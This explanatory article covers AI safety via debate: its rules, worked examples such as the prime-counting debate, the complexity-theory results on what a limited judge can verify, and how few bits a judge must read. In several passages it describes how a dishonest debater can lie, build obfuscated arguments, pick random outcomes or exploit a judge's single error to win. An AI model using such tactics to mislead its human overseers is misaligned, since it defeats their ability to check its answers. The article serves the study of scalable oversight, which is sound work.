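# What a limited judge can verify in an AI debate

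## What is an AI debate, and in what sense is its judge limited?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

The proposal for AI debate starts from a weakness in training with human feedback. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce themselves, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip, but their feedback stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticism in turn. A debate continues this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

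### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

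The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a false answer. But in experiments, experimenters often assign the sides in advance. The honest debater is then the one arguing for the correct answer, and the other is the dishonest debater.

Debate is mainly a training method. A model plays against a copy of itself many times, and the verdicts serve as its reward. After training, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates.

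### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge deciding at this point would probably choose Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. That seems to settle the matter in Alaska's favor, but Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

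The debate ends when one debater resigns because it does not believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling certain does not end the debate. In this example, the judge could have felt certain after Bob's first answer and again after Alice's objection, but both times an important fact was still missing.

A full comparison of holiday destinations would cover far more than passports. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Hawaii is also an option. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, in which each statement branches into the possible replies to it. The tree is too large to show to a person. The debate follows a single path down it.

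One path can represent the whole tree because each debater chooses its branches to win. If Bob picks his strongest objection and it fails, his weaker objections would have failed too. This reasoning assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater makes the best available move, expecting the other to do the same. If the holiday judge can correctly rank any two destinations, debaters who play optimally need only their two opening answers. Alice has to start with the best destination, because Bob would beat any other by naming a better one.

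The game is stricter than a conversation between people. Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. She should lose, even if Hawaii is a good suggestion, because Bob had given a sufficient counterargument to Alaska. If debaters could change their answers, new branches would open up and the debate would no longer test Alice's first answer.

Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people while at OpenAI, described the same structure in an interview with Daniel Filan. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other goes down it looking for a flawed claim. If the search ends at a claim the judge can see is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the tree. Barnes added that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opposing debater played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. A judge cannot tell from a single transcript alone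 whether a better objection existed.

### The central claim

The method depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that training will settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

One reason to believe this is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In a game that Irving and colleagues played informally, the debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photo shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green above or below the spot. Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first, and each new lie gives Alice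 something else to check.

The claim seems to fail for some arguments. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce a long false argument with little effort, while its opponent has no efficient way to find the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes these obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for the theory of debate. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the debaters' abilities as well as the judge's.

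### The terms that the proofs use

Proofs about debate need a precise definition of the judge, so researchers take one from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem requires. A polynomial-time judge is an algorithm whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the length of its input. If the power is two, a debate twice as long takes about four times as long to judge.

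P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve without help. Deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than one is in P. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer. Deciding whether some delivery route under 100 kilometres visits every address is in NP. Finding such a route may be very hard, but anyone can add up the distances on a proposed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the still unproved conjecture that NP contains problems outside P is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

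PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues compare P to a judge who answers questions alone and NP to a judge who checks one system's answer. They prove that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debate is played optimally.

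Some questions, such as whether a contract clause says what the client wanted, depend on human judgement, and no one can write down an algorithm to answer them. For these cases the theory uses an oracle, a black box that answers any single question in one step. A debater or judge can ask the oracle about the clause and get a yes or no, but cannot inspect how it reached that answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the oracle represents human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings.

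Two further terms describe what a set of debate rules guarantees. Take the claim that a contract contains no clause allowing the supplier to raise the price. Completeness means that, if the claim is true, its defender can get it accepted whatever the opponent says. Soundness means that, if the claim is false, the opponent can get it rejected whatever the defender says, in this case by pointing to the clause. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, with *c* and *s* as fixed probabilities:

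- completeness requires that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least *c*, against every possible opponent
- soundness requires that the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most *s*, against every possible defender
- *c* is greater than 1/2 and *s* is less than 1/2.

When neither the debate nor the oracle involves chance, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*. Both guarantees apply only when the honest debater follows its prescribed strategy. If the opponent in the contract example overlooks the clause, soundness no longer guarantees that the judge will reject the false claim.

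### Four limits on a judge

A judge can be limited in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The holiday judge might lack the time to compare every destination, or might be able to read only one page of a long transcript carefully. The judge might have no way to find out whether the expedited passport service exists. Or the judge might have wanted to go to Bali all along, and give too much weight to arguments for it.

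In the original theorem, by Irving and colleagues, the judge has limited computing time. It sees the whole debate and can process it, but it cannot search the tree of arguments, as the debaters can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps this limit on the judge and studies how to rule out obfuscated arguments.

Attention is a matter of how much the judge has to read or answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this judge loses nothing, in the same way that an amateur can check a game of Go move by move and then count the score. They add that people who judge in this way may be weaker or make more errors. There are two ways to measure attention, and both use the word "query":

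- Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge reads from the question and the transcript. The transcript itself can be much longer.
- Brown-Cohen and colleagues in their 2023 work count the questions that the judge puts to the human-judgement oracle, and limit the judge's running time as well. Li and colleagues also count questions to the oracle.

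Looking up a bit of a transcript takes almost no effort, while a question to the oracle may take an hour of a lawyer's time, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

In many experiments, the judge is limited by having less information than the debaters. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, which made it hard to test debaters who reason better than their judge. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters information the judge could not see, and described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Their judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

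Two rules in that test helped the honest debater. The first made the dishonest debater name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without this rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The second rule stopped both debaters from lying about the colour of a pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debate depends on this second rule, since debating the result of a coin toss is no use if the coin stays covered.

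Later experiments hide a text passage, rather than an image, from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes these as cases where the judge lacks decisive evidence and debate can help by revealing parts of the passage. A good result in these experiments doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot reason through it, as in the original theorem. Economists study a related limit in models of listeners who can check only part of what a speaker tells them.

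An unreliable judge gives wrong answers to questions it is able to judge. Irving and colleagues were worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. One of the remedies they list is a majority vote among several judges. A vote works well against random mistakes because they tend to cancel out, but it does much less to correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

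*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, separates random from systematic error by replacing the oracle's fixed answer to each question with a probability distribution over answers. Asking the same question again reduces random error but repeats any systematic error, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. The post assumes that people are wrong on no more than a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

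There is evidence that the concern is practical. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests whether debate can move people and language models away from mistaken prior beliefs.

### Bounded rationality is a different idea

Readers who know some economics may think a limited judge means a boundedly rational one. The term "bounded rationality" comes from Herbert Simon, who objected to economic models in which people have complete information and always find the best option. In 1955 he set out to describe behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that people and other organisms really have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Simon's *Rationality, bounded*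 (2008) likewise names limits of knowledge and computational capacity.

These overlap with two of the limits above, but Simon wanted to know how people decide under them. One of his answers was satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough, looking at the options in turn and taking the first one that meets it. This saves effort but sometimes misses a better option later.

A polynomial-time judge makes no such trade. It runs its algorithm to the end, and its answer to the final small question is always correct, because the theorem allows the judge's algorithm to be chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error". The time limit restricts only how fast the judge's work grows as the input gets longer, so an algorithm could need a thousand years for a one-page debate and still run in polynomial time.

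In the holiday debate, a satisficing judge whose standard is "somewhere warm" may stop listening as soon as Bob names Bali, before anyone mentions a passport. The rule that debate continues until one side resigns gives some protection against this, provided the judge is still willing to change their mind. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

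## What can a polynomial-time judge decide if both debaters play perfectly?

With perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. To prove this, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, but the debaters have unlimited computing power. The proof is easier to follow if the debate starts with no statements and grows by one at a time.

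### From no statements to many

Without debate, the judge reads a question q and computes an answer H(q). This is enough to answer questions in P, such as whether a particular delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where people supply the right answers and a model learns to reproduce them.

Now Alice makes one statement, x, and the judge computes H(q, x). In the earlier delivery problem, Alice names a route and the judge adds up the distances. The answer is yes if some x makes the judge output 1, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this form make up NP. This is like reinforcement learning, where a model finds its own solution and people only score it.

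If Bob can reply, the judge can also check claims that nothing better exists. Suppose the question is whether any of the shortest delivery routes begins by crossing a certain bridge. Alice names a route x that crosses the bridge first. Bob can name any route y, and he wins if y is shorter. The judge adds up two distances instead of one. Alice is right if she has a route that no reply can beat, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀y means "for every y". Questions of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP.

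The order of turns can decide who wins. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the numbers match. If she chooses first, Bob picks the other number and she loses. If Bob chooses first, she copies him and wins.

Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula:

| Statements in the debate | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
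| One | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, the second level of the hierarchy |
| A fixed number, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ⋯ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP, the nth level |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | The same formula, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE |

Complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than P, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they are equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer every question in PSPACE without debaters.

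### The proof

The theorem by Irving and colleagues states that, for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves L in polynomially many steps. Their proof takes two lines. The first is a textbook result: for every such L there is a polynomial-time H, and a polynomial number of statements n, such that

q ∈ L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ⋯ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

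Here q ∈ L means that the correct answer to q is yes. The second line describes the formula as a debate in which Alice chooses every x that follows a ∃ and Bob chooses every x that follows a ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can always find a statement that keeps the rest of it true, whatever Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. Optimal play therefore gives the correct verdict.

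*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) illustrates this with a game played on a formula. The formula is a list of short conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true". The players take turns setting the variables, and the first player wins if all the conditions hold. Checking the conditions at the end is quick, however hard it was to choose the values.

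Every problem in PSPACE fits this pattern because a debate can repeatedly cut a very long computation in half. A program that uses 100 bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the program ever stops, it must stop within that many steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and repeat forever.

Alice claims that the program ends with the answer yes. She states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the computation he disputes. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge runs that step to see who is right. Alice has written about 10,000 bits and Bob 100. Lecture slides from the University of Washington present the same argument as a game about finding a path through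 a network, in which the second player's move amounts to "I doubt this half".

A debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn. This might take exponential time, but the computer would only have to store the current debate and its position in the search. So debate can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

### A debate about prime numbers

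Irving and colleagues apply the halving method to counting primes. There are 6 primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are 7. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They might continue as follows:

| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
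| 1 | 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, and 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, and 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, and 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge now tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

Alice would still have lost if she had hidden the extra prime somewhere else. Her two counts must add up to the number she is defending, so if that number is too high, at least one of the counts is too high. If she had started with the true count, 6, Bob could not have won. Whichever half he disputed, she could have kept giving true counts until the judge tested a number she had described correctly.

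In this debate the judge does four additions and one primality test, while a direct count would need 16 tests. For numbers up to 100 bits long, the judge would do 100 additions and only one primality test. Testing every number in that range at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

That comparison overstates debate's advantage a little, because there are faster ways to count primes. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 10¹⁵ steps, roughly the square root of the number of candidates, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. The judge's share of the work is still tiny, even though it includes reading every count Alice gives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge can manage with reading much less.

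The same method works for averages. To check a mean over a million customer records, the debaters would halve the set about 20 times before reaching a single record. Irving and colleagues point out that even a simple statistic needs a debate this long, and that the debaters need a way to describe each subset that the judge can understand.

### Where the theorem comes from

The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that can split into several copies. At some splits at least one copy has to succeed, and at others every copy does. They used the same halving argument to prove that the problems this machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

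Chandra and colleagues had games and logic in mind, and they also described the copies as parallel processors reporting back to a parent. Feigenbaum retells their result as a contest between two players with unlimited computing power, who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. The 2018 debate model is almost exactly the same. Irving and colleagues added the idea of using it to train AI systems, with a person as the referee.

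Feigenbaum also reports that, in suitably designed games, coin tosses can replace one of the two players and the referee can still decide every problem in PSPACE. So a second clever debater isn't strictly necessary for problems with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the theorem behind this fails when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement, whereas competing debaters can still help.

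Other researchers studied refereed games, in which the referee exchanges private messages with each player. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, and the main results to a 1997 paper by Feige and Kilian. With one round of questions, the referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, this grows to EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Feige and Kilian showed that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, and according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Koller and Megiddo showed that such games can't decide any problem outside it.

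Limiting a player's memory can help the referee even more. Feigenbaum reports that if the player arguing for "yes" cannot reliably remember earlier rounds but the opponent can, the referee can decide everything in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time.

Cross-examination is a similar device in AI debate. It means questioning a fresh copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate, so the copy cannot adapt its answers to later moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes and Christiano with using it to extend debate to NEXP. In all of these games, the extra power comes from rules that make it harder for a debater to keep a false story consistent, not from a faster judge.

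### What the proof assumes

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that the judge's limited time need not restrict a system, which would then be limited only by the strength of the models and people's ability to train them. How well this applies to real debates depends on several assumptions.

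The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime debate, the debaters still have to do the work that the judge avoids, because Bob can only pick the false half if he knows how many primes each half contains. In the example with 100 bits of memory, the debaters may have to run the program for 10³⁰ steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls unlimited computing power a "too-strong assumption", and later protocols are designed to avoid it.

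Optimal play is also demanding. If Bob had disputed the range from 0 to 7 in the first round, Alice could have defended her count of 4, which was correct, and won the debate with a false total. Bob can't go back and change his choice, and longer debates give him more chances to make a mistake. If he picks correctly in 99% of rounds and his mistakes are independent, he catches the lie in 96% of debates with four rounds, but in only 37% of debates with 100 rounds.

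Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system can play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest and will only miss some arguments, but they say this hope is "far from a solid argument". They also knew of no theory that guarantees training will settle near optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

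A debate also needs enough rounds. If the debate about 100-bit numbers stopped after 50 rounds, the disputed range would still contain 2⁵⁰ numbers, far too many for the judge to test. Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. In a debate of 100 moves about who wins a board game, Alice could claim that the game will last longer than that. Bob then tries to win within 100 moves, and if he fails, that supports Alice's claim. The judge must not accept such claims too easily, or the debaters could avoid every question.

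The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge believes 15 is prime. Alice then wins the debate in the table, and Bob cannot win by disputing a different count, because all the others are correct. Even in a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Alice can defend a false total if the judge is wrong about one number and she knows which one. A judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will do against a debater who chooses the final question.

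Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that level, which experiments would have to test.

Finally, someone has to be able to write the question down formally. The advantage of a formal question is that a judge can sometimes check an argument without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who disagree about a theorem in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both accept these statements:

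- The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.

Alice denies that the free functor is unique, even though this follows from what she has accepted. A judge who has never heard of functors can therefore see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't know.

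Many everyday questions, such as whether to interview a job applicant, have no such form. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, much as Bob challenges a count. But a false total of primes always contains a false count somewhere, because the total is a sum, whereas a bad hiring recommendation may weigh true statements poorly without containing a false one. Irving and colleagues say the procedure works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. Li and colleagues leave such judgements to the human-judgement oracle.

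### Random simulations

The halving method runs into a different problem when the computation involves chance. Suppose an insurer wants to know what a typical century of flooding looks like in a town with a 10% chance of a flood each year. Alice reports a simulated century with no floods. The chance of this is about 1 in 38,000, so her report is badly misleading.

Bob disputes one half of the century, then one half of that, until a single year remains. Alice says there was no flood that year, and the judge finds nothing wrong, since nine years out of ten have no flood. Alice can choose the random outcomes herself, so every step of her simulation can be plausible while the steps together are deceptive. This could not happen in a simulation without chance, because each state would allow only one next state and a false result would always contain a false step.

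This example doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem. The insurer could fix the random numbers in advance and make them part of the question, which would leave only one correct simulation. But the debaters would then have to predict exactly what happens under those numbers. Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially where small changes have large effects, as in the weather.

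Irving and colleagues consider two other replies that Bob could make. One is to point to a quantity that behaves implausibly over the whole simulation. This works for the town, because a typical century has about 10 floods and Alice's has none. But they doubt that such a quantity exists for every misleading simulation.

Bob could also present a second simulation that looks just as plausible but supports a different decision, which would show that single examples cannot settle the question. However, a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a reasonable simulation. Irving and colleagues left the design of a natural protocol for random simulations as an open problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took up this problem in 2023, along with the limits on the debaters.

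## How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

The judge in the debate about prime numbers reads every count Alice gives, but in February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can skip almost all of a debate if the debaters play perfectly.

Debate Query Complexity is a measure for yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. One debater argues for yes, the other argues for no, and they take turns writing bits for a number of turns fixed in advance. The judge then makes queries, each of which looks up one bit of the input or the transcript, and can use each answer to choose the next query. The Debate Query Complexity of a question is the smallest number of queries that lets the judge always decide correctly when the honest debater plays well.

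### Checking one gate of a circuit

A circuit is a computation broken into gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose three inspectors vote on whether a bridge is safe, and the question is whether at least two voted yes. The first and third voted yes, so the input is 1, 0, 1 and the correct answer is yes. Four gates are enough to work this out:

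| Gate | Rule | Correct value | What Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vote 1 AND vote 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Vote 1 OR vote 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Vote 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (the answer) | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Alice argues for "no". She writes down a value for every gate, and the last value must be 0, or she concedes. Bob then writes the number of one gate, gate 3. The judge reads Bob's two-bit gate number, Alice's value for gate 3, and the gate's two inputs, which are vote 3 and Alice's value for gate 2. Both inputs are 1, so the gate should output 1, but Alice wrote 0. She loses after the judge has read five bits.

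Alice could have written 0 for gate 2 instead, which would have made her value for gate 3 consistent. Bob would then have pointed to gate 2. If the final value is false, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. If two inspectors had voted no, Alice could have written the correct values and Bob would have had nothing to point to.

With three votes, the judge would do better to read the input, but debate reduces the reading when the input is large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 queries, where log₂ s is the number of bits it takes to write a gate number. Doubling the number of gates raises this limit by one query. The judge needs at most 23 queries for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

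They also give a method that works backwards from the answer. Bob says which input to gate 4 is 1, and picks gate 3. Alice then has to say which input to gate 3 is 0, and picks gate 2. Bob then picks vote 1. The judge reads these three choices and the vote itself, which is 1, so Bob wins after four queries. This method takes one query for each level of the circuit, plus one, so it suits shallow circuits. If a million gates are arranged in 1,000 levels, it takes up to 1,001 queries, while pointing to a single gate takes 23.

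### From circuits to PSPACE

The judge's part of the debate has a circuit of manageable size, even though the PSPACE problem being debated may not. The judge runs a polynomial-time algorithm on the transcript, and every such algorithm has an equivalent circuit with polynomially many gates. After the original debate, Alice writes out every gate of the computation the judge would have done, and Bob points to one he disputes. The judge then checks only that gate. If judging the debate about 100-bit primes takes a billion gates, the judge can decide it with 33 queries.

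Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a fresh copy of a debater.

If the number of gates grows as a fixed power of n, its logarithm grows in proportion to log n. This gives one half of the paper's main theorem, which says that the functions decidable with O(log n) queries (at most some constant times log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

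The "/poly" means that the judge also receives advice, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. All contracts of exactly a million bits share the same advice, which may differ for contracts one bit longer. The theorem includes advice because Debate Query Complexity only requires that a suitable judge exists for each input length. The advice can be a table that describes this judge by listing which bit to look up next after each possible series of answers. For 20 queries, the table covers about a million possible look-ups. The theorem holds even if nobody knows how to compute the table. For ordinary PSPACE problems, a program can generate the judge's circuit, so the judge needs no advice.

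For a million-bit input, the judge is guaranteed to need very few queries, but the number depends on the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that such an input requires "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is, but their formula guarantees a figure close to this only when the judge's circuit has about as many gates as the input has bits. If the number of gates is the square of the input length, the guarantee is 43 queries, and if it is the cube, the guarantee is 63.

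### Why the judge can't read much less

Suppose a debate is about whether a million-bit input contains an even number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer. Each query to the input has two possible results, so it can lead to at most two different next queries. A judge limited to 19 queries can therefore reach at most 524,287 of the bits, and it can't settle a dispute about any of the others. The judge needs at least 20 queries, and 23 are enough because just under a million gates can compute the answer.

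Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge needs at least log₂ n queries for any function that depends on all n input bits. Randomness hardly helps, since a judge who looks in random places and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries, or 17 in this example.

The proof uses two inputs that differ in one bit and have different correct answers. Alice plays honestly for one input while Bob plays honestly for the other. The transcript they produce is a valid debate for both inputs, so the judge must read the differing bit to know who is right.

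No one knows whether any problem in NP needs many more queries than this minimum. If a problem has small circuits, a judge needs few queries, so proving that a problem needs many queries would also prove that it needs large circuits. For example, a proof that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries, only six above the minimum, would show that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. That would be a breakthrough, because the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a specific problem in NP is about 5n. Complexity theorists expect hard problems to need far larger circuits, but they have found this extremely difficult to prove.

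### Reading a few random bits

A judge can read even less of the transcript if we don't count reading the input. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who has time for only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that, with the right debate format, this voter can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The voter always accepts a true claim if its defender plays well, and accepts a false claim at most half the time if the opponent plays well. Repeating the check makes this error as unlikely as the voter wants.

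The debaters play a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. In every round, a debater writes out the record so far and adds a reply to the opponent's latest choice. The judge reads the last two rounds. If those rounds contain a finished game, the judge checks whether the chosen values make the formula true.

If the game isn't finished, one debater has been stalling, so the judge picks two consecutive earlier rounds at random and compares them with the last two. An honest record only grows, so a debater who stalls must leave out replies or change the record in most rounds. With 100 variables and 1,983 rounds, the judge reads at most four rounds and accepts a false claim at most 10% of the time.

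Each round is long, so the judge checks random samples instead of reading whole rounds. The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different moves differ in a large share of their bits. Even a small change to a move therefore alters many bits, and the judge is likely to find it by sampling. At the end, the defender of the claim gives a proof that a judge who read the rounds in full would have accepted the claim. This proof is written so that the judge can check it by sampling too.

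In the circuit debate, the judge uses Bob's pointer to find the gate to check. With a million gates, reading the pointer takes 20 of the judge's 23 queries. A randomised judge instead uses about log n coin tosses to choose which bits to read, and the tosses don't count as reading. Condon and colleagues note that, without coins, a judge who reads a constant number of bits can decide only the problems in P, which it could decide without the debaters.

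The 1995 approach makes the debate much longer. Drucker estimates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that the length grows at least cubically, even with better tools for the final proof. Much of the extra length comes from repeating the record in every round. Drucker instead has the debaters use a code designed for conversations over an unreliable line, where a fraction of the bits may arrive wrong. If the claim is false, the honest debater can ensure that the transcript differs in a fixed share of its bits from every transcript the judge should accept. The judge can then detect the false claim by sampling bits, without the repetition.

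With this method, the debate's length is roughly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit, apart from logarithmic factors. If the length grew with the cube of the circuit's size instead, a circuit of a million gates would require a debate of about 10¹⁸ bits.

### A judge who sees three statements at a time

A judge who can follow only three statements at a time still has to read the whole debate. Irving and colleagues say this judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if the statements can be polynomially long.

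The length matters because each statement has to include whatever the judge will need next. In the prime debate, one window could contain Alice's split of a range, Bob's choice of a half, and Alice's split of that half. The judge checks that her two new counts add up to the one Bob disputed, then moves on by two statements. If Alice changes a count, the judge sees the old and new figures in the same window. For 100-bit numbers, each of her statements might take a few hundred bits.

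If neither the statements nor the judge's memory can grow with the question, the judge becomes much weaker. Demirci and Say, in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, study a judge that reads a debate in order with a fixed amount of memory. Without coin tosses, this judge can decide only very simple questions, such as whether a text contains an even number of commas. With a constant number of coin tosses, it can decide everything in P. If its memory can grow with log n and there is no limit on its coin tosses, it can decide everything in PSPACE in polynomial time.

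The coins let the judge make a spot check. The debaters argue about a computation that moves several markers back and forth over the input, and the defender reports what each marker is on. The judge can follow only one marker, so it picks one at random without telling the debaters which. It may miss a lie about another marker, so it repeats the check over several rounds.

In earlier versions, a defender whose lie went unnoticed could prolong a round forever. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) solves this by letting the opponent concede a round after such a lie, so the judge can start again with a new secret choice. For a debate with four markers, 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses are enough to keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, however long the input is. The judge still has to read through the debate, so this saves memory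 but not time.

### Bits and human time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort needed to judge a debate grows with log n. This holds if each query takes a person about the same small amount of effort, which is doubtful for both kinds of transcript.

In the code that Condon and colleagues use, a single bit can record whether another string has an odd number of 1s in certain positions. A lawyer who reads that bit learns nothing about the contract. Software could do the check, but then the verdict would depend on the software rather than on the lawyer's judgement.

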